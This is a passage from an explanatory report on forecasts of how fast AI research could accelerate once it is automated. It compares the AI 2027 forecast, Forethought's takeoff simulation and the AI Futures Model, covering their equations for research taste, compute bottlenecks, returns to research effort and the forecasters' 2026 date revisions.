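A value of 0.8 still allows research input to rise eightfold when AI multiplies labour by 900, but it prevents labour alone from sustaining the growth that an accelerating takeoff needs.

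Whitfill and Wu put this input into Jones's equation to work out when progress at a fully automated company would accelerate without more chips. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that *r*, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so a weight of one-third would require an *r* above 3. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case even a fixed staff of humans would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

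The calculation behind SAR's multiplier assumes that every tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same proportion, which is equivalent to setting σ to 1. Its 40% figure gives labour a weight of about 0.6. If labour's weight were one-third, in line with its share of spending, people working 30 times faster would make research 3.1 times faster instead of 7, and the estimate of 26 would fall to about 12.

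The six safety researchers' answers suggest that σ may be below 1. If people work at 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute, and each tenfold change in compute has the same proportional effect, then ten times the compute should make them 1.67 times as fast. The researchers said 1.18 times, so they expect losing compute to hurt them much more than gaining it would help. However, the Twitter answers are closer to 1.67, and neither poll is strong evidence.

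Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper over the period, and companies used much more of it per employee. The comparison gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that companies can easily substitute compute for labour and vice versa.

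They then considered whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If so, research depends on how many experiments near the scale of a leading model a company can afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew faster than compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

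The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong fraction would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but a changing one could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They also call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

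Better algorithms do not remove this bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion. To remove it, AI researchers would have to learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model assumes a fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs to large ones, but that ability might improve as the AI improves. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs.

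Forethought's interviewees gave reasons why limited compute might or might not hold back AI research. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But some methods work only at scale. One researcher said that training on human feedback helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. Another expected AI researchers to make progress on fine-tuning, prompting and tools, which require much less compute.

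### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI agents as the extra labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

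The managers' answers would probably not show which value of σ is right. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers makes research 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.46 times if it is 2. Few managers could judge their team's pace that precisely. With ten times the labour, research is 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times as fast, and an experiment could plausibly detect those differences. Companies can multiply AI labour by ten far more easily than human labour, though the result would apply only to work that current AI can do well.

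Researchers would also need to measure how often improvements found in small training runs still work in the largest ones. Only companies with enough compute to train leading models could test that directly.

### Long training runs

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At a multiplier of 25, researchers would make more than six years' worth of human-only progress during one such run, so the resulting model would be badly out of date.

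Companies could avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of starting again. In *AI 2027*, the leading company generally stops training from scratch after the SC. Companies could also use gains in training efficiency to shorten training runs. Cutting a three-month run to less than four days, a factor of 25, would use about 4.6 doublings of training efficiency that could otherwise go into a more capable model.

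Forethought tested this trade-off by requiring training runs to become twice as fast whenever the pace of software progress doubled. In a typical accelerating case, the pace then doubled after every six doublings of software instead of every five. The estimated chance of fitting three years of ordinary AI progress into one year changed by only about a percentage point.

The effect is small only if developers can keep turning efficiency gains into shorter training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far developers can shorten runs, or how much they can improve a model without training a new one.

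## Turning research effort into calendar time

The AI doing the research improves between milestones, so the progress multiplier rises too. In the *AI 2027* forecast, it goes from 25 at the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 250 at the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The 19 years of human work between them would take nine months at a multiplier of 25, but four weeks at 250. To get a date, a forecaster has to decide how the multiplier rises from 25 to 250.

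### Crossing a single gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially. Suppose the gap contains *H* years of human-only work, and the multiplier grows from *m*₁ to *m*₂ by the same percentage with each year of that work. After a fraction *x* of the work, the multiplier is *m*₁ × (*m*₂/*m*₁)^*x*. Each small piece of work takes its human-only length divided by the multiplier at that point, and adding up all the pieces gives a calendar time of

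(*H*/*m*₁) × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁).

The term *H*/*m*₁ is how long the work would take if the AI never improved. The other two terms reduce this time by a factor that depends only on the ratio of the two multipliers. If the multiplier rises tenfold, the gap takes 39% as long as it would at the starting pace.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Average pace | Calendar time | Published median |
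|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 10 times | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 64 times | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 594 times | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The first result is slightly higher than the published median because it leaves out the 15% chance of no gap. Including that chance lowers the calendar time to 0.34 years.

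The simulation varies the human-only times but keeps the multipliers fixed, so each step's calendar time is its human-only time multiplied by a constant. This makes the published intervals easy to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland's table gives an upper end of 56 years for SAR to SIAR, which looks like a misprint. The formula converts the upper end of the human-only time, 380 years, to about 6 years, and their range of dates for SIAR ends in 2034.

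Fixed multipliers also make the calendar intervals too narrow. One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's methods gave a range of 8 to 139 for SAR's multiplier, and they list the omission of this uncertainty as one of the forecast's limitations.

| Milestone | Median date if SC arrives in March 2027 | 80% interval | Date in the *AI 2027* story |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
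| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

The medians for the three steps add up to about nine months, but the median run takes 13 months to get from SC to ASI, because one slow step is enough to delay a whole run. In the story, ASI arrives four months before the forecast's median. Lifland told Filan that the forecast influenced the relative timing of the milestones, but that the team made few changes to the story's timing because moving the dates meant so much rewriting.

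FutureSearch's forecasters expected the step from SAR to SIAR to take a year, with a range from 0.1 to 2.1 years. They estimated that it requires only 11.5 years of human work, which would take about two months with the *AI 2027* multipliers. Their two medians imply an average pace of roughly 12 times human speed, compared with 64 in *AI 2027*. The two groups therefore disagree much more about the speed-up than about the amount of research.

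### The path between two multipliers

Assuming an exponential rise affects the answer even when the end points stay the same. The table shows how long 19 years of human work would take if the multiplier went from 25 to 250 in different ways.

| Path of the multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|
| Stays at 25 until SIAR arrives | 9.1 months |
| Rises by an equal percentage with each year of work | 3.6 months |
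| Rises by an equal percentage with each doubling of the research stock | 3.1 months |
| Rises by an equal amount with each year of work | 2.3 months |
| Jumps to 250 at the start | 0.9 months |

The path on which each doubling of effort brings the same percentage improvement fits best with the rest of the *AI 2027* calculation, which assumes constant returns to each doubling. It puts more of the improvement early in the step, when each year of work adds proportionally more to the stock of research effort. It differs from the path Kokotajlo and Lifland used by only about two weeks.

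An "exponential" multiplier could rise exponentially with either work done or calendar time. If it rises exponentially with calendar time, the step takes 2.3 months, the same as if it rose linearly with work done. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a multiplier interpolated "over time", but their published medians of 0.3 and 0.16 years for the last two steps match only an exponential rise with work done.

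On that path, the first half of the work takes 76% of the time, so the starting multiplier matters more than the final one. Cutting SAR's multiplier from 25 to 12 would lengthen the step from 3.6 to 6 months, while raising SIAR's from 250 to 1,000 would shorten it only to 2.4 months.

The path matters most when the multiplier starts near 1, as it did in the companion model that *AI 2027* used to date the first SC. That model used a multiplier of 1.1 for the present and 8.5 for the SC. Its code interpolated exponentially between them, so the multiplier halfway to SC was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

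The critic titotal ran the model backwards and found that the multiplier fell below 1 in earlier years, which would mean that AI tools had slowed research down. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that this was a mistake. They had meant to interpolate the gain over human-only research, because they thought going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. The gain rises from 0.1 to 7.5, so at the halfway point it is √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87. Adding 1 gives a multiplier of 1.87.

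Software work that would take a company 60 months without AI help would take about 23 months with the faulty path and about 32 with the intended one. In the forecasters' full simulation, correcting this error alone made the median date for SC nine months later. The same correction would lengthen the step from SC to SAR by only about 2%, because subtracting 1 makes little difference to multipliers of 5 and 25.

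### Doublings that get shorter

The gap formula needs a multiplier for both the start and the end of the gap. A forecaster with an estimate of *r*, the returns to research effort, can instead follow progress one doubling at a time without defining any milestones.

Assume that AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and twice as good software provides twice as much research labour. One doubling of software then takes 1/*r* effort doublings, which multiply the research stock by 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling of software starts from this larger stock, so it needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. The workforce is also twice as productive as it was at the start of the previous doubling. The time for each doubling, relative to the one before, is therefore

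*b* = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is above 1, this doubling-time ratio, *b*, is below 1 and progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, the next takes *bT*, the one after that *b*²*T*, and so on. When *b* is below 1, this infinite series has a finite sum, *T*/(1 − *b*).

| *r* | *b* | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Never completed |
| 1 | 1 | Never completed |
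| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 times the first doubling |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 times the first doubling |
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 times the first doubling |

Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives a more general condition. If a capability *I* always grows at a rate of at least *a* × *I*^*n*, with *n* above 1, it becomes infinite within a time of *I*₀^(1−*n*)/(*a*(*n* − 1)), where *I*₀ is its starting level. If it grows at a rate of at most *a* × *I*^*n*, with *n* no greater than 1 and *a* bounded, it does not blow up in finite time. In the simple model of AI research above, *n* is 2 − 1/*r*, so it exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does.

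No real software becomes infinitely good. The infinity comes from assuming that *b* stays constant forever. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, blow-up comes after about 20.5 months. About 15 hours before blow-up, software would already be more than a million times better, and the next doubling would take about four hours. Long before then, experiments would take longer than a doubling, and researchers would have to wait for them. Fixed hardware also limits how good software can get, since, as Forethought points out, no program could make a basic calculator think like a top human expert.

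Oddly, the blow-up date also doesn't depend on the starting level once the doubling times are set, a point that came up in the argument over the companion model. That model applied the same series to AI time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

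The forecasters replied to titotal that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should have a much longer doubling time. They recommend shifting the whole curve to a later date, so that an AI with a 15-minute horizon always improves at the same rate. This resolves the paradox, but it makes the blow-up date depend heavily on an accurate measurement of the current doubling time. A 20% error in the first doubling time changes the time until the blow-up by 20%.

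The forecasters also found an error in the time-horizon graph on the *AI 2027* website. They had intended each doubling of the horizon to be 15% faster than the last, but the code applied the 15% speedup to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The published curve rose too fast in 2025, though it reached a similar level to the intended curve by the start of 2027.

### Forethought's simulation

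Forethought's August 2025 model, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, deals with the infinity by making returns fall as software improves. It starts when AI has fully automated a company's research and holds computing power fixed from then on. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the recent doubling time of software, about 3 months, and divide it by the initial speed-up from full automation. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days.
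2. Double the software and add the doubling time to the clock.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).
4. Reduce *r* by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero when software hits its ceiling.
5. Return to step 2.

The 3-month doubling time in the first step is partly a judgment. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. Forethought shortened this to 6 months to include improvements made after pretraining, then to 3 because better AI researchers contribute more than extra copies.

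The factor *p* in step 3 is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the amount of AI labour doubles. The formula for *b* above sets it to 1. Forethought's median is 0.3, to allow for duplicated work and the fixed supply of chips. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before when *p* is 0.3, and 89% as long when *p* is 1. A low *p* makes any acceleration or slowdown much more gradual, but doesn't change whether progress accelerates.

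Forethought reports its results in "years of progress". One year of progress is the amount AI has recently improved each year from hardware and software combined, which corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute. By this measure, the first version of ChatGPT was about three years of progress ahead of GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was about three years ahead of that version.

Forethought attributes half of progress to computing power. With hardware fixed, software improvements have to make up that half too, so one year of progress requires two years' worth of ordinary software improvement, or eight doublings. These years are not comparable with the human-only years in *AI 2027*, because they include the effects of growth in staff and computing power.

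The next table runs the calculation with Forethought's median inputs, including a ceiling 11 years of progress away.

| Years of progress | Software doublings | *r* | Length of the next doubling | Time since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.09 | 9 days | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 16 | 0.98 | 9 days | 5.0 months |
| 3 | 24 | 0.87 | 10 days | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 32 | 0.76 | 14 days | 10.3 months |
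| 5 | 40 | 0.65 | 27 days | 15.0 months |

This run fits about 4.4 years of progress into the first year. If the doubling time had stayed at 11 days, the total would have been about 4 years, so most of the compression comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, and the feedback from AI improving itself adds little. Progress accelerates only until *r* falls below 1, which happens after less than two years of progress, and by the end of the first year it is much slower than at the start.

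Forethought ran the calculation many times with different inputs. It drew the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, *p* from 0.15 to 0.6 and the distance to the ceiling from 6 to 16 years of progress.

| Progress achieved | Within 1 year | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought says these results should be trusted to at most one significant figure, and summarises the one-year figures as about 60% and 20%. Compressing ten years of progress into one requires a distant ceiling and returns that stay high until software is close to that ceiling. Compressing thirty years into one would require either a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away or a new kind of AI that improves without needing much more effective compute.

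Forethought's estimate of the chance of at least three years of progress in one is less sensitive to its assumptions than its estimate for at least ten. In one variant, Forethought let the speed-up from AI build up over five years before full automation instead of arriving all at once. The chance of at least three years barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of at least ten rose to 32%. Forethought thinks the increase probably comes from the inputs it changed to suit the earlier starting point, where *r* is higher and the ceiling is further away.

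### How high the ceiling might be

The ceiling is the least certain of these inputs. Forethought estimates it by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, and Forethought supposes that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸. AI training would then have to become about four orders of magnitude more efficient to match the brain. Forethought widens this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

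It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. The largest improvement comes from using more data. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, at one per second, while the standard rule for training language models calls for about 20 data points per parameter. If that rule applied to brains, learning from more data with a smaller brain could save a factor of 10 to 100,000. The other improvements include more relevant data, better learning algorithms and freedom from the physical limits of nerve cells.

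Together the items came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought lowered the upper end to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. The total of 6 to 16 far exceeds anything in the historical record. The largest gain Forethought cites is Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency for GPT-2-level performance improved by two orders of magnitude in three years.

Other models assume very different ceilings. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's 2023 model allowed software to improve by a factor of 10¹² by default, while GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, allowed 10⁴, which they consider far too low. On Forethought's scale, a ceiling of 10⁴ leaves room for at most four years of progress, so software alone could not produce ten years of progress, however fast it improved.

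Forethought roughly calculates that its model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the *AI 2027* median. The two forecasts start from AI systems of somewhat different ability, but the initial pace of research is similar, at 5 times the human-only pace for the SC and 8 times the recent pace for Forethought's automated company. The main difference is that the *AI 2027* multiplier then rises 400-fold on the way to ASI, while in Forethought's median run the pace of research peaks at about 11 times the recent rate and then falls.

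## Modelling skill, experiments and computing power together

The *AI 2027* forecast used separate estimates for the length of each gap between milestones and for the speed-up at each end of it, and its method did not ensure that they were consistent. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which calculates both from one set of equations. In these equations, better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI. The model simulates this feedback loop in small time steps, starting from the present.

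The forecasters describe three stages. AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, then matches the best human researcher's taste (SAR), and then goes beyond the human range. The same equations apply throughout, but coding matters most in the first stage and taste in the last.

### Coding labour and experiments

The model treats coding as a range of tasks, from easy to hard. The share that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI automates all of coding at a definite point instead of only approaching full automation. AI also becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do.

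Plentiful work on one coding task makes up only slightly for scarce work on another. If AI could do 90% of the tasks at almost no cost, the human coders would all move to the remaining 10%, which would then get ten times as much labour as before. With the model's default setting, total coding labour would rise about 32-fold. Under Amdahl's law, it would rise only tenfold, because extra work on the automated tasks would add nothing.

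To allow for the stepping-on-toes effect, the model takes roughly the square root of coding labour, which reduces the 32-fold gain to 5.6-fold. It then combines coding labour *L* with the compute available for experiments, *K*, to get "experiment throughput", *X*:

*X* = [*γ* × (*K*^0.65)^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × (*L*^0.5)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

Whitfill and Wu used this kind of formula. The median value of *ρ* (rho) is −0.155, which makes the elasticity of substitution 0.87, so a shortage of chips eventually limits what extra coding can do. If labour and compute had equal weight, automating 90% of coding would raise throughput only 2.2-fold. The limit is very uncertain. The forecasters' 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

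One reader of the model doubted that the formula holds for such extreme amounts of labour, because the developers estimated its parameters by asking about human researchers. A superhuman researcher might find ways to run the same experiment on fewer chips, or coordinate many workers better than people can. The developers agreed that AI and human workers should ideally have different penalties for working in parallel.

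### Taste and the rest of the loop

Research effort *R* is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste, *T*:

*R* = *T* × *X*.

Taste multiplies all of throughput, so doubling taste doubles research effort even if chips are scarce. This relationship expresses Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply to Amdahl's law as an equation. It also means that improving taste can keep accelerating research after extra coding stops helping.

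The model uses the company's average taste. AI replaces every researcher whose taste it surpasses, and the others carry on as before. AI taste therefore contributes little for a long time and then a great deal. If the median researcher's taste is 1 and the best researcher's is 3.70, an AI with a taste of 1 raises the average by only about 12%, since it replaces only the weaker half of the staff. An AI as good as the best researcher multiplies the average by about 3.4.

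Research effort improves software efficiency, *A*, through Jones's growth equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *R*,

leaving out a constant that sets the units. There is no separate *λ* here because the model has already allowed for duplicated work in calculating throughput. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute, *C*, gives effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *A*.

Effective compute (*E*) then determines how much of the coding AI can automate and how good its taste is, which completes the feedback loop. Each doubling of effective compute raises AI taste by *m* doublings, so taste is proportional to *E*^*m*. The forecasters find that the model's limit on taste usually has little effect before artificial superintelligence (ASI).

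### When taste alone makes progress accelerate

Suppose AI does all the research and nothing improves except its taste. Coding labour and chips stay fixed, so throughput is constant and research effort rises only with taste. Substituting *A*^*m* for *R* in the growth equation gives a growth rate for software proportional to

*A*^(*m*−*β*).

Each doubling of software improves taste by a factor of 2^*m*, but also makes the next proportional improvement 2^*β* times as hard. If *m* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as software improves, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. If *m* is smaller, progress slows.

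The December medians were 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*, so taste improved slightly too slowly to keep up. The forecasters express the result as the doubling-time ratio *b*, applied to the speed-up from AI:

*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2.

Each doubling of the speed-up takes about 20% longer than the one before, whereas with the *AI 2027* medians each took roughly 30% less time. The 20% applies to doublings of taste, each of which requires about four doublings of software, so each software doubling takes only about 5% longer than the last.

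### The same gap counted in effort doublings

The two parameters also give the returns to research effort. One doubling of research effort yields 1/*β*, or about 3.2, doublings of software, and each of those yields *m*, or 0.248, doublings of taste. The returns measured in taste are therefore *m*/*β*, or 0.79, compared with about 2.9 for the *AI 2027* calculation on the same measure.

The following comparison is calculated from the published medians, and the forecasters did not report it themselves. It ignores growth in compute, gains in coding and the limit on taste. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two median-to-best gaps above SAR, so its taste is 3.70 × 3.70 = 13.7 times as good as SAR's. That is 3.8 doublings of taste, which require 15.2 doublings of software. Those in turn require 15.2 × 0.315 = 4.8 effort doublings.

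| SAR to SIAR | *AI 2027* | AI Futures Model, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in taste | 10.6 times | 13.7 times |
| Returns to research effort | 2.9 | 0.79 |
| Effort doublings | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Growth of the research stock | 2.25 times | 28 times |
| Human-only time from a stock of 15 years | 19 years | about 400 years |

The wider gap between the median and the best researcher explains only about half a doubling of the difference, and the rest comes from the lower returns.

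The calendar times differ less than the human-only times. If SAR made research 25 times faster, as in *AI 2027*, and the speed-up then rose in proportion to taste, the 400 years of work would take about 2.9 years. The equivalent *AI 2027* calculation gave about three months.

Even 2.9 calendar years may be too long, because a stock of 15 years is hard to reconcile with a *β* of 0.315. If people working without AI could still triple software efficiency in a year, the growth equation would put the stock at about 2.9 years of their work. The same 4.8 doublings would then take 77 years of human-only time and less than seven calendar months. A forecaster could therefore accept the newer model's much larger gap and still expect SIAR within a year of SAR.

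### Why the newer model expected slower progress

The new model's slower progress does not come from assuming that ideas run out faster. Its developers regard their estimate of *β*, 0.315, as fairly aggressive, meaning favourable to fast progress. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a similar growth equation with a *β* between 0.3 and 1, so 0.315 is near the most favourable end of that range.

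The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to *m*, the rate at which taste improves. *AI 2027* had no separate estimate of this rate. For the new model, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI systems had gone from ordinary human performance to the best human performance on other tasks, and assumed that taste would improve at a similar rate.

With the resulting median, AI needs about 200 times as much effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's. Getting from there to SIAR takes another factor of about 40,000 (200 squared). A tenfold increase in effective compute improves taste 1.8-fold, which is lower than both conversions mentioned earlier, 2.2 and 4. If the new model's *β* were applied to the old forecast's human-only times, an increase of less than fourfold would take AI from the median to the best researcher, a very short distance compared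 with the history the forecasters used.

Past crossings of the human range are better evidence than a direct guess about human-only time, because they are observations of AI. But they come from tasks that people could score, and AI may learn those faster or slower than it learns to choose experiments. They also cover only the human range, and two-thirds of the distance from the median researcher to SIAR lies above that range.

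### What growing compute adds

*AI 2027* held chips fixed, so a takeoff with low returns could stall for decades. In the new model, the company keeps acquiring chips. Larger training runs raise effective compute, which improves taste without new research, and more chips for experiments raise throughput.

SIAR needs 15.2 more doublings of effective compute than SAR. If training compute grew eightfold between the two, it would supply three of those doublings, leaving 12.2 for software. The step would then take 3.8 effort doublings instead of 4.8, and the research stock would have to grow about 14-fold instead of 28-fold. The extra experiments would shorten the calendar time further.

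Compute growth can also stop the slowdown altogether. For software to keep growing at a steady rate *g*, research effort has to grow at *β* × *g*. If compute grows at a rate *c*, taste grows at *m* × (*g* + *c*). Setting the two equal gives

*g* = *m* × *c* / (*β* − *m*).

With the December medians, software would eventually settle at 3.7 doublings for every doubling of compute. This figure counts only the improvement in taste. More chips for experiments would raise it, and the limit on taste would eventually lower it. The figure is high because *m* and *β* are close, which means that even fairly small outside growth has a large effect. Progress would be fast but steady, and would last only as long as compute keeps growing.

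For this reason the forecasters call the new model less "binary" than the old one. It gives less probability to takeoffs of a few months and to takeoffs of many decades. They think it still underestimates the chance of reaching ASI within ten years, because it leaves out AI's help in designing and building chips and in expanding the wider economy.

### The forecasts of December 2025

A median case without a taste-only singularity still left a substantial chance of one. In the simulations run with Lifland's parameters, each with different inputs, the AI Futures Project found that:

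- in 38% of runs, taste alone was enough to make successive doublings faster;
- in 17% of runs, the acceleration was at least as strong as in *AI 2027*, with a *b* below 0.7;
- the chance of getting from a superhuman coder (SC) to ASI as fast as the *AI 2027* median was also 38%, though this is a separate result.

The last figure is much higher than 17% because coding gains and growing compute can produce a fast takeoff without a strong effect from taste.

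The model's median run took about five years to get from the Automated Coder to ASI. Lifland's own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was 1.5, largely because of factors outside the model's equations. Lifland raised the model's probability of making that step within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The three-year figure rose more mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware and the economy, which takes time to build up. Lifland also expected companies with abundant AI labour to move into kinds of research that need fewer chips.

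In the model, early arrival of SC was also correlated with fast takeoff. Among runs that reached SC in 2027, 35% had a *b* lower than the *AI 2027* median, about twice the share among all runs. This is because some inputs speed up progress both before and after SC, and because the forecasters assumed that AI systems that learn coding quickly also tend to acquire taste quickly. Kokotajlo was not sure that earlier arrival means faster takeoff, because if full automation came late, companies would have far more chips by then, and the first methods to work might be inefficient enough to leave many easy improvements.

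### A simpler model without taste

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler version with eight, to see how much of the forecast would hold without the detail. His version has no separate term for research taste. It assumes that people do only the tasks AI cannot, so if AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, human labour on each remaining task is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*). The fraction approaches 100% as effective compute grows but never reaches it.

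Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and half of the work in January 2026 and that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year. The median simulation passed 99% automation of AI research in 2032, and in most simulations research output grew 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Large accelerations therefore do not require superhuman taste, at least if compute keeps growing as Kwa assumed.

The simpler model gives little information about the gap between SAR and SIAR, which is entirely a difference in skill. Kwa presents it as a forecast of when automation arrives and notes that takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient. The simpler model supports the larger model's treatment of coding and compute, but it can't be used to check *m*.

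Kwa's main criticism concerned the starting point. The December model estimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating METR's time horizons. METR considers these horizons too poorly defined to show whether their growth is speeding up, and the model's assumption about this could move the Automated Coder's date by two decades.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

The forecasters' next revision showed that their dates depended heavily on the time horizon. According to the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task that an Automated Coder must complete with 80% reliability from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. His median date for the Automated Coder moved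 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to locate the milestone, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Of these, they prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at a leading company. It is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would have.

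The simple version assumes that the gain over unaided work, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The evidence for the first two numbers is weak. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, reported an average uplift of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. After correcting for one unusually strong model, Lifland and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. They suspect that staff overestimate the help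 they get, but a constant overestimate would affect the level much more than the trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder and reads off the corresponding capability. The method uses audited or at least widely reported figures, but revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

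All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement gives those dates only limited support, because the same forecasters chose the inputs to each method and already had a date in mind. Each forecaster then combined the methods using personal weights and adjusted the result.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median date for the Automated Coder | 90% chance by |
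|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

The new anchors change when takeoff begins but leave the equations for taste unchanged. Two other changes in August affected the takeoff itself, in opposite directions. One made the model simulate the leading company's training runs, so a better algorithm helps only once the company has trained a system with it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

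The other change was a higher estimate of how fast taste improves, prompted by early results from a new test of research taste. Lifland raised the rate at which AI moves up the human scale by about 10%, and raised the ratio between the best and median researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4. If every other input stayed at its December median, these changes would raise *m* from 0.248 to about 0.29, and each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last instead of 20%. Kokotajlo and Halstead used higher rates still. With the same *β*, their medians would put *m* at about 0.37 and 0.36, high enough for taste alone to accelerate progress. Lifland's median case falls below that threshold, although all three forecasters used the same equations and fairly similar numbers.

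In November the group moved its dates again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

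## Testing how far each assumption moves the forecast

Small differences in inputs were enough to separate Lifland's median case from Kokotajlo's and Halstead's in August 2026. Sensitivity tests show how much a forecast depends on each input. In the simplest kind, a forecaster changes one input, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the forecast.

### Changing one input

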